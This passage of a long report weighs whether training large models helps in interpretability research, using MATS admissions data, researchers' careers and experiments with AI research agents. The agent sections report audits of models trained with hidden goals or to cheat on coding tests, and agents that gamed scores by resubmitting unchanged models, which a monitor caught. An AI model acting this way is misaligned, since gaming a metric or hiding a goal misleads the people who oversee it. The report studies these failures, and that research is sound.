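Machine-learning engineering had about the same odds ratio in all three groups, so on these figures interpretability mentors valued it no less than other mentors did. They stood out for favouring applicants with strong mathematics and relevant research. Comparisons across columns are rougher than comparisons within one, because the scores were standardised separately for each group of applicants.

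In the written summary, mathematics has a strongly negative weight for the control and oversight streams, but the table gives it a coefficient of +0.15, or an odds ratio of 1.2. One of them must be wrong, and the analysis doesn't show which. For interpretability, the summary and the table agree.

The interpretability result also depends on very few people. The author gives no margins of error for it, but a rough calculation is possible. Even if all 41 ranked applicants were among the 325 and the five scores were uncorrelated, the standard error of each coefficient would be about

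1 / √(325 × 0.126 × 0.874) ≈ 0.17,

where 0.126 is 41 divided by 325. The odds ratio could then plausibly lie anywhere from 2.3 to 4.4 for mathematics and from 0.9 to 1.7 for machine-learning engineering. The real ranges are wider, because some ranked applicants probably lacked a score and strong applicants tend to do well on several scores at once. One or two mentors with a taste for mathematics could also have produced much of the difference.

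The mathematics score came from a language model's reading of an application, not from a mathematics test, so it may partly reflect a prestigious degree or general academic ability. The engineering score is just as hard to interpret, because someone who had fine-tuned many small models could presumably earn a high one without ever using a cluster. The result is consistent with the view that linear algebra matters more than engineering in interpretability research, but neither score measures experience of large-model training.

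### What the earlier filter hid

The mentors never saw most applicants with low composite scores, and the composite gave machine-learning engineering two and a half times the weight of mathematics. This filtering makes engineering look less important among the remaining applicants.

Suppose each extra point of engineering skill adds 0.4 to the log-odds of selection. If engineering scores have a standard deviation of 1 among all applicants, the standardised coefficient is 0.4. If the filter removes most weak engineers and reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, the coefficient drops to 0.24, even though mentors value each point as much as before. The filter would have narrowed the range of mathematics scores less. The mentors' choices therefore show what they wanted from people whose engineering was, in most cases, already good enough for MATS.

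*Are the composite weights right?* pools all the empirical streams and finds a slightly negative coefficient for machine-learning engineering. Research skill had the largest coefficient and mathematics the second largest. The sample was 480 applicants, 65 of whom were ranked by at least one stream. Taken literally, the negative coefficient would mean that better engineers had a worse chance of being ranked, but the paper suggests that overlap between the technical scores may have caused it. If people who are good at machine-learning engineering are usually good at software engineering too, a regression can't reliably divide the credit between the two skills. Replacing MATS's weights with the fitted ones only slightly improved how well the composite predicted rankings, raising the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

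*Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median correlation of only about 0.20 between a stream's ranking and the composite, with negative correlations for some streams.

The eight interpretability streams didn't include Nanda's, which has its own selection process. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of his trainees who also went through the general process. Nine passed the composite filter and 14 failed it. Five of the nine and eight of the 14 received a ranking from at least one stream, so those who failed the filter were about as likely to be ranked as those who passed. No stream ranked any of the 892 other empirical applicants who failed the filter and had no special route past it.

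Nanda may have ranked some of the eight himself, so this doesn't prove that other mentors agreed with him. But it suggests that judging applicants on a 12-hour piece of research selects different people than having a language model read their applications. The analysis offers no evidence about which of them later did better research.

Some MATS streams also tried to measure research judgement directly by asking applicants to assess an imaginary research proposal. In *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 26 of the 55 people with the top grade and 6 of the 50 with the lowest grade for an honest attempt. The test predicted rankings about as well as the composite did, but the correlation between test and composite was only 0.03, so the test mostly measured something that the engineering, mathematics and research scores did not. However, mentors could apparently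 see the results, so the test may have predicted their choices partly by influencing them. MATS now gives applicants to the empirical track one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical implementation.

### Getting in and doing well

A programme can select for a skill that matters little. MATS's best evidence on this comes from CodeSignal, a standard programming test that applicants to three earlier cohorts took. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who were, with their mentors' ratings.

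| Cohort | AUC for predicting admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 |

Applicants with higher test scores were more likely to be admitted in every cohort, but participants with higher scores were not rated better afterwards. The author concludes that MATS should give the test less weight or drop it.

The results are good evidence that coding scores do little to predict ratings among those admitted to MATS, but they don't show that MATS could safely admit people who can't program. Only people who got in have ratings, and those who got in with poor coding scores must have impressed the reviewers in some other way. Their other strengths would push the correlation between scores and ratings towards zero, or below it, even if coding skill helped everyone. The test also covers general programming, not the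 training of neural networks.

Other information from applications predicted ratings somewhat better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses education, coding scores and reviewers' grades to predict ratings. In its table, these features explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts, although the accompanying text gives a figure of less than 25% for all of them. The true figures are probably lower than those in the table, because a regression with seven features and 55 people would explain about 13% of the variation on average even if the features were random numbers.

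The ratings also do little to separate one skill from another. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims, but a single factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation in their scores. The author attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates everything about them highly. Such ratings would make it hard to distinguish a fellow with excellent hypotheses and poor engineering from one with the reverse.

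In May 2026, mentors hadn't yet rated the summer cohort. Once they do, MATS could check whether the interpretability fellows with high mathematics scores did better work than those with high engineering scores. To learn anything about training experience, MATS would also need to record which fellows had trained large models before they arrived.

### Papers and jobs

Publications are easier to count than research skill, but the available counts cover all of MATS, not only interpretability. According to figures in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 57 of 75 tracked alumni from cohorts 6.0 and 6.1 had published at least one paper after the programme, as had 56 of 73 from 7.0 and 7.1. Only 12 of 87 from cohort 9.0 had published, but they had had about six months to do so.

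In the two latest cohorts with reviewers' grades, the grade for previous publications best predicted whether a participant would publish. This limits what publication counts can show about training, because people who had already learned to finish a paper, in any field, were more likely to finish another.

MATS reported in 2025 that it had supported more than 450 researchers, and that 80% of those who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It said more than 200 had gone to organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, one of Nanda's earlier scholars, had been an independent researcher and had maintained TransformerLens, an open interpretability library. MATS later listed him as head of model transparency at the UK institute.

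These results are impressive, but the programme takes only about 4–7% of applicants, which makes it hard to separate what fellows learned from what they could already do. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* summarises a survey in which the 123 alumni who chose to respond credited MATS mainly with giving them connections and a stronger CV, more than with teaching them skills directly. Fellows may therefore get later jobs in interpretability partly through people they met, as well as through having the skills the work demands.

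## Accounts of researchers who moved from model training to interpretability

Admissions records show whom mentors choose, but not what people who have trained large models find easy or hard when they move to interpretability. Several well-known researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have made that move. Their careers provide detailed examples but only weak evidence about skill transfer, because a list of jobs and papers doesn't show which old skills they still use.

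### Emmanuel Ameisen

Ameisen, the first author of *Circuit Tracing*, spent years applying machine learning to commercial products and wrote a book about it. He then fine-tuned production models at Anthropic. In a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, *The Utility of Interpretability*, he said he had followed interpretability from outside and joined the team when his fascination grew strong enough.

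Ameisen thinks the skill that carries over best is getting quickly from an idea to a result, which he called "90% of the value". Few researchers can leave the testing of their ideas to an assistant. The most productive ones find the shortest way to test an idea themselves, and much of that work is engineering. He has seen colleagues at Anthropic move to a completely different field and do this just as well.

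Ameisen's account is direct testimony that something transfers, but the skill he describes is broader than model training. Nanda teaches beginners to run fast experiments on GPT-2 Small, so people can learn the habit without fine-tuning a production model. Ameisen also said that execution was certainly the hard part of fine-tuning, but only to some extent the hard part of interpretability. He was encouraging listeners to join the field, which gave him a reason to make the move sound easy.

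Some of his experience was less useful. He said his book, which covers tasks such as launching a fraud detector, was very different from his current research. Experience may even have misled him about whether Claude plans its rhymes ahead. He joked that this planning doesn't surprise people who know nothing about machine learning, while people with years in the field, himself included, had insisted that a next-token predictor couldn't do it. Engineers who work with a training objective every day can easily mistake it for a description of what the model computes.

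Before he moved, Ameisen worried mainly that interpretability would never work on a real model. The team had recently published its first dictionary-learning results, on a tiny transformer. Extending the method to Claude took a lot of work but succeeded. He now thinks interpretability is easier for newcomers than many other fields, because they can study open models without a cluster and have relatively few concepts to learn.

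### Leo Gao

Gao's earlier work was closer to large-scale pretraining. In July 2020, he founded EleutherAI with Connor Leahy and Sid Black as an online chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 openly. His GitHub page features two of the group's projects: GPT-Neo, which splits GPT-style models across processors, and a framework for testing language models on standard tasks.

At OpenAI, Gao did much of the engineering for the 2024 SAE study. According to the paper's contribution statement, he wrote the training code and worked on GPU programs, parallelism, numerical precision and data processing. He also ran most of the experiments on scale and architecture. This work closely resembles a pretraining engineer's, so his earlier experience very probably helped.

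He also designed one of the study's tests of quality, which checks whether an SAE has found properties that people already expect a model to represent. The test uses 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. For each task, it fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wz + b))

to every latent separately, where z is the latent's value before the TopK rule and p is the predicted chance of a "yes". The score is the error of the best latent. Running a model through a long list of standard tasks is routine in language-model evaluation, but Gao and colleagues warn that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

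Gao, who posts on the forum LessWrong as leogao, has argued there that saving compute in training requires understanding at a different level of abstraction from the one that explains how a model generalises. He doubts that even a full understanding of a GPT model would make training much cheaper, and expects ordinary capabilities research to achieve far more for the same effort. He was discussing whether interpretability helps training, but if the two kinds of understanding are that different, knowing how to train a model efficiently may also reveal little about what it has learned.

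Gao's work on weight-sparse transformers needed both training and interpretability skills. The method requires pretraining new models, which he considers an unfortunate side effect but accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean. He also thinks the published estimate of the extra compute is pessimistic, because his team focused on getting the method to work and put little effort into efficiency. A researcher who had never trained a language model would find it hard to judge how much of that compute was avoidable, and might have abandoned the idea.

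### Jeff Wu and Tom Henighan

According to his CV, Jeff Wu trained GPT-2 and the early versions of GPT-3, scaling OpenAI's largest models from 110 million parameters to more than 6 billion. He also trained reward models there, including one used for the first test version of OpenAI's instruction-following models. Before OpenAI, he built infrastructure at Google and at a cloud-computing start-up.

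Wu was one of the four core researchers on the 2024 SAE study, but he didn't write its training code. He studied how removing individual latents changes the model's output, analysed latents that are active unusually often, and helped look for latents relevant to safety. He also built the website for exploring latents and managed the other core researchers. His CV predates this work, so we can't use it to judge whether training GPT-2 helped him. His work on the study does show that someone with his background could do the analysis as well as the engineering.

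Tom Henighan came to language models from physics, after a Stanford doctorate on how atoms vibrate in solids. He writes on his website that he then worked as a machine-learning engineer, studied scaling laws at OpenAI and contributed to GPT-3. (Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size, data and training compute.) He was one of Anthropic's first employees and helped build and manage its infrastructure for training and evaluating large models.

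Henighan's role in interpretability seems to have changed over time. He was one of the four core infrastructure contributors to the 2022 study of in-context learning. In 2023, he was the first-listed author of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, on how toy models trained on a limited number of examples memorise them. That project needed little of what he had learned from large training systems. This experience was more relevant to his next project, the 2024 study that extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. He doesn't comment on how any of these skills transferred.

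### How scaling-law research helped with SAEs

Alec Radford, first author on the GPT-2 paper, has contributed to interpretability without changing careers. In 2017 his group found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a language model it was training. In 2024 he advised Gao and colleagues on the 61-task test, and on optimisation and scaling.

Radford's most specific contribution was a suggestion about curve fitting. Gao and colleagues wanted to predict how an SAE's reconstruction error y falls as a quantity x, such as the number of latents, increases. The simplest rule is a power law, y = αx^β, where β is negative. Radford suggested adding a constant:

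y = αx^β + e.

The constant e is the error that remains however large x becomes. Suppose α is 1, β is −0.5 and e is 0.1. As x goes from 100 to 10,000, the power-law part drops from 0.1 to 0.01, but the total error only drops from 0.2 to 0.11. A researcher who left out the constant would overestimate how much larger SAEs reduce the error.

The team was at first unsure that SAEs should have such a floor, but the constant made its curves fit substantially better. One possible reason is that some of each activation is noise, with no structure for a dictionary to capture. Gao and colleagues cite a 2020 paper for this form of scaling law, by Henighan and colleagues, including Radford, which reported the same pattern in transformers trained on images, video and mathematical problems.

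Another method from language-model training worked less well. To compare models of different sizes, engineers often find the lowest loss achievable with each amount of compute, even if the models would improve with more training. Gao and colleagues tried this with SAEs but called it "arguably unprincipled". People train language models for their predictions but SAEs for their latents, and a wider SAE can reach a low error more easily even if its latents are no better. The team therefore trained other SAEs until they stopped improving, for which the best learning rate was about a quarter of the best rate for the first method.

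Both examples are stronger evidence about transfer than a CV is. For the constant, a named person brought a specific idea from scaling research, and it improved the result. For the compute budget, the researchers had to think about what an SAE is for before they could see the problem with a method that training engineers use all the time.

### Who did what on large projects

The 2024 contribution statement also shows how the four core researchers divided the work.

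| Researcher | Building and training | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | Training code, GPU programs, parallelism; most scaling and architecture experiments | The 61-task test; how well explanations match latents |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | Two rival SAE designs; SAEs at different places in GPT-2 Small | How SAEs underestimate active latents; groups of related latents |
| Henk Tillman | Infrastructure for collecting activations | Automatic explanations; searching for interesting features |
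| Jeff Wu | Infrastructure for measurements; website for exploring latents | Effects of removing latents; latents that are active unusually often |

All four built software and analysed results, but Gao did most of the work that resembles training a language model. The others could study a 16-million-latent SAE without needing to know how to split it across hundreds of processors. Colleagues outside the core group also contributed important ideas, including Gabriel Goh, who suggested the TopK rule that the design depends on.

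Anthropic's early papers separated the roles more clearly. Nelson Elhage was the only person credited with both core research and core infrastructure on the 2021 study of transformer circuits, and no one had both credits on the 2022 study of in-context learning. Both papers list Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson as core contributors to research but not to infrastructure.

Large interpretability projects also need skills beyond model training and mathematics. Ameisen told Latent Space that data visualisation specialists built tools for drawing the diagrams in Anthropic's circuit papers, and that researchers then laid out each diagram by hand. Once the infrastructure existed, generating a graph from a prompt took minutes.

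### Researchers who came by other routes

Several people who lead interpretability research came from other fields. Dan Mossing, who leads OpenAI's interpretability team, used to be a neuroscientist. Joshua Batson leads Anthropic's work on circuits. The host of his Stanford lecture, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, introduced him as a pure mathematician by training who had worked on genomics and microscopy at a biomedical research institute. The paper of the same title (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) lists both Batson and Ameisen, a former fine-tuning researcher, as core contributors.

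Nanda did several research internships after graduating from Cambridge, then joined Anthropic to work under Chris Olah. He told 80,000 Hours that he had found it depressing to hear that neural networks were inscrutable, and that Olah's discoveries in image models changed his mind. Olah doesn't fit neatly into either group, because he had years of experience with neural networks before he co-founded Anthropic but spent much of that time explaining them. He had worked at Google Brain and led interpretability research at OpenAI.

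Some people start much younger, including RowanWang, a 17-year-old LessWrong user who took up transformer interpretability in October 2021, mainly to learn, and described several months of mostly exploratory work. This supports Ameisen's view that newcomers can begin without much preparation, though starting early doesn't guarantee good research.

These careers are strong evidence that people can excel at interpretability without having trained large models, but they don't show that the experience adds nothing. Batson and Mossing both work at companies where colleagues can build whatever large training systems the research needs, so they may benefit from training experience they don't have themselves.

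### Where people get stuck

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Sam Zimmerman writes that engineers who want to join interpretability often need to learn machine learning fundamentals and get used to the challenges of basic science. He says academic researchers more often lack experience with large codebases and fast-moving teams, and suggests they practise by fixing bugs or adding tests in mature open-source projects. An engineer from a pretraining team would probably already know the fundamentals and be used to large codebases, so the most likely gap is basic science.

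Nanda told AXRP that interpretability was nothing like the other machine learning he had done. He felt partly like a mathematician with a formal object to study and partly like a natural scientist running experiments on a confusing organism. He predicted that some people who did badly at interpretability would do well elsewhere in AI safety, and vice versa, but he didn't name anyone who had tried the work and disliked it.

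Researchers who have publicly given up on complete explanations of models, such as Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, usually blame the goal rather than their own skills. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he still thinks researchers were right to find out how far they could get. Neither man's account covers how an experienced training engineer copes with circuit work.

*Circuits Updates* includes an example of getting stuck. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey studied a prompt that spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to answer. They had planned to use the prompt only as a comparison for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) that had partly worked. But the attribution graph suggested that the model wasn't reacting to the idea of making a bomb. When they tested this by changing "make" to "detect", the model still refused.

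They couldn't explain why. When they traced the refusal backwards, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent computation the transcoder fails to reproduce. Some latents that seemed specific to making bombs also responded just as strongly to usernames and code containing the word "bomb". Careful hypothesis testing led to the discovery and exposed the misleading labels, but a more accurate transcoder, which someone good at training could have worked on, might have let them trace the refusal further.

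Researchers whose move fails are much less likely to describe it publicly. A training engineer who spends three months on circuits, finds nothing and returns to the old team has no paper to publish and little reason to write about the experience. Job changes don't reliably show who failed, since people also leave for better pay or more urgent projects. The researchers themselves may not know whether they lacked a skill or chose a behaviour that has no simple explanation.

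### Survivorship and general ability

It is hard to judge from these careers how well training skills transfer, because nobody has published how many trainers attempted the move to interpretability. The backgrounds of Nanda's MATS scholars are hard to use for the same reason. Ten prominent former trainers would be impressive if 50 had tried, but much less so if 200 had.

Researchers also choose whether to move into interpretability. Ameisen recalled a meeting at which everyone on Anthropic's interpretability team said they had joined at least partly because they had read one of the team's papers. Training engineers who found those papers dull presumably stayed where they were, so those who moved may have been unusually well suited to the work.

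The numbers are too small in any case. Gao makes this point about anecdotes in general, from his experience of surveying people at a conference on whether they knew the abbreviation AGI. He says that a researcher needs about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference of ten percentage points. The usual approximation for the size of each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

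where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 7.84 allows for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If half of all mathematicians succeeded and three-quarters of former trainers did, which would be a very large advantage, a study would still need about 55 people from each background. Ameisen, Gao, Wu and Henighan are only four.

Chance also affects careers. According to Wiblin, Nanda joined Google DeepMind expecting to work as an individual researcher, but took over the interpretability team when its leader stepped down, despite having no management experience. He has evidently done well, but an equally skilled researcher on a team without a vacancy would have a less impressive CV.

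Even with many more cases, it would be hard to separate the effect of training experience from that of these researchers' other skills. Wu has a mathematics degree from MIT and came in the top 200 in the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI is also a mathematician. She helped release large open models such as GPT-NeoX and BLOOM, and wrote a review of interpretability with Heimersheim, Ortega and colleagues (2025). Training experience may have helped both of them succeed, but their mathematics may have mattered more.

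Henighan is the hardest case to interpret. Before he worked on language models, he published research on microscopic magnetic pumps, instruments that measure hundreds of DNA molecules at once, and vibrations in iron. He then helped discover scaling laws. Someone who can do good research in that many fields might have done equally well in interpretability without any experience training large models.

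## Experiments in which AI agents do the engineering or the research

Most of the researchers in those accounts changed fields before AI agents could do much of their work. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as running a program, and uses the result to choose the next one. If agents can now do the engineering in an interpretability project, newcomers need less engineering skill, and skill at the tasks agents do badly becomes more valuable.

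In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS scholars from six months earlier had been strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and he credited a good part of the improvement to better language models. One scholar had used GPT-5 to build a working model-comparison agent in a day. This is one mentor's impression, and stronger applicants could explain some of the change.

### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

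In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a concealed flaw and another tries to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that played this game on the same reward-pleasing model as earlier human teams. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal only 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. When many copies worked in parallel and another process pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

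That gain is smaller than it sounds. If the attempts were independent, just four would include at least one success 43% of the time, since 1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43. Either the copies tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling step often failed to select the right answer.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read the many transcripts it flagged.

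Sheshadri and colleagues used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate their 56 model organisms, and allowed it ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write varied passages for the target to continue. When the agent had to write those passages itself, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs.

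The agent also used SAEs unevenly. Latents about AI governance helped it detect one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed latents for the format of such problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a later study by Karvonen and colleagues in which activation oracles and similar tools gave agents no clear advantage.

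Agents have done better at comparing two models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and that the agent identified the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than baselines that used prompting.

### Agents that study latents and circuits

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can search the 131,072 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the one that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The agent writes sample texts, sees which latents they activate, and submits one latent. The best of the ten agents, which was based on Kimi K3, scored 65.8 over 20 concepts, compared with 85.6 for reference latents that human experts picked.

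The agents nearly matched the experts at separating texts that express a concept from similar texts that don't, with a best score of 92.9 against 98.9. They did much worse at steering, where their best score was 31.5 against 57.8. The steering comparison favored the experts, though Tan and colleagues present the gap as a weakness in testing causes. The agents could measure only activations during their search, so they couldn't try steering with a latent before submitting it. Some of the expert latents came from public steering presets, which people had presumably picked because they steered well.

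The total score can mislead too. A third of it depends on how high the latent ranks among all those active on the concept:

rank score = 100 × 2r₀ / (r + r₀),

where r is the average rank of the agent's latent and r₀ that of the expert's. GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese latent that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert's, but it got only 4 points for rank because it was about 49 times further down the list.

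The records of individual searches show that Claude Opus 5 designed good controls but did not always act on the results. It found a latent with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer". The activation was 44, so the model rejected the latent, concluding that it detected the letters "cat" rather than the animal. When looking for a Portuguese latent, the model compared a Portuguese text with its English translation, but it submitted a latent that was more active on the translation (4.5) than on the original (3.8).

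In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could explain circuits in 84 small transformers built to carry out known algorithms. They told the agent which components made up each circuit. The agent then had to observe each component, guess its function and test the guess by intervening on it. The best model at this put 79% of the components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Another model described 83% of the overall tasks correctly.

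The stronger models usually started with hypotheses that fitted what they had observed. They failed more often at later steps, by planning incomplete tests or writing code that didn't run. 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code worked, compared with 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a real circuit for adding three numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

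Khan and colleagues left out the indirect-object circuit because agents may remember it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked to list the circuit's components without running any experiments, gave the exact attention heads and their functions. Reproducing a famous result may therefore be no evidence that an agent can do research.

| Agent | Task | Result | What people supplied |
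|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, investigator | Find one model's hidden goal | 13% alone, 42% with pooled findings | The tools |
| Anthropic, test writer | Write a test for a behaviour | Worked in 88% of runs | The behaviour to test |
| Anthropic, conversation agent | Find any worrying behaviour | 7 of 10 | Review of the transcripts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Find hidden behaviours in 56 models | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Tools, with filters for noisy output |
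| Tan and colleagues | Find the latent for a concept | 65.8, against 85.6 for experts | The concept and a trained SAE |
| Khan and colleagues | Explain the parts of a circuit | 79% of categories, 83% of tasks | The location of the circuit |

### Two unpublished research questions

In all of these tests, someone else had decided what the agent should look for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set agents a harder problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that new data differ from what a model of tabular data can handle. Both projects led the agents to experiment on models' internals, so they resemble interpretability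 more than most tests of AI research do.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, GPU time, internet access and $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

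Both research papers were poor and received clear rejection scores, the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and said the results seemed to follow from choices made after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected that the second agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after trying a few that failed.

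Both graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents then dismissed their best hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

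Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model found better data but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses. Its experiments were again underpowered and contributed nothing new.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core team acknowledges that it is sceptical about runaway AI progress. The agents may have looked worse because they had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure. Still, only a very generous grader would overlook a sweeping negative conclusion drawn from a few failed signals.

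### Ten problems with a score

Agents did far better when their success was measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents fine-tune small open models to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For every benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method achieved,

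(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method achieves 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.42 but the geometric mean is only 0.26, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one of them.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

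Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. More surprisingly, 30 further runs that began with a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

But people had chosen the faults, checked the benchmarks and required improvement on several benchmarks at once. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their gains didn't generalise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

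These agents cost about $4 an hour each and supplied two of the five training skills: optimisation knowledge and metric-driven judgement. They are now cheap competition for people whose main strength is improving a model's score on a fixed metric.

### Whether judgement becomes the scarce skill

Judgement should become more valuable as agents speed up engineering. If engineering takes 60% of the time on a project and deciding what to do takes 40%, making the engineering ten times as fast would cut the project to 46% of its original length, and decisions would fill 87% of that time. A researcher who decides well would then have a larger advantage over one who only codes well.

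This assumes that the engineering is finished correctly, and someone has to notice when it isn't. The seeding error in SmolLM3 was much harder to notice than a crashed machine, because the loss curve looked healthy while the model fell behind. None of these experiments gave agents a problem of that kind on a large training run. Encouragingly, one of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding, and the main agents caught five cases in which their helpers had invented or misreported results. But an agent can't yet be left to check its own work if it submits a latent that its own control has ruled out.

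*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent sabotages it. Many of the tasks are hard for people to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody detects. Explanations of a model's internals are often hard to check too. People may be quicker to suspect the kind of failure they have dealt with often, whether that is a bad training run or an explanation based on a false circuit.

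These experiments don't show whether agents can maintain large private codebases. The agents working on the NeurIPS questions wrote their own code from scratch, left it scattered across many folders, and in one case saved an access token in the project's files. Chen and colleagues ran a test inside Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. But to keep the trials cheap and fast, they let the agent change only the data, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could maintain the training system. In April 2026, Anthropic was still asking for at least five years of software experience when hiring interpretability engineers.

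Judgement may not stay scarce either. Agents already propose sensible hypotheses, and human suggestions didn't improve their results on the ten measurable faults. On the open questions, the agents were bad at choosing data that could settle the matter and at abandoning failed approaches. Those weaknesses could shrink quickly. In the search for latents, agents' scores closely followed their models' general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.80, so better models may become better interpretability researchers without any special training. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research.
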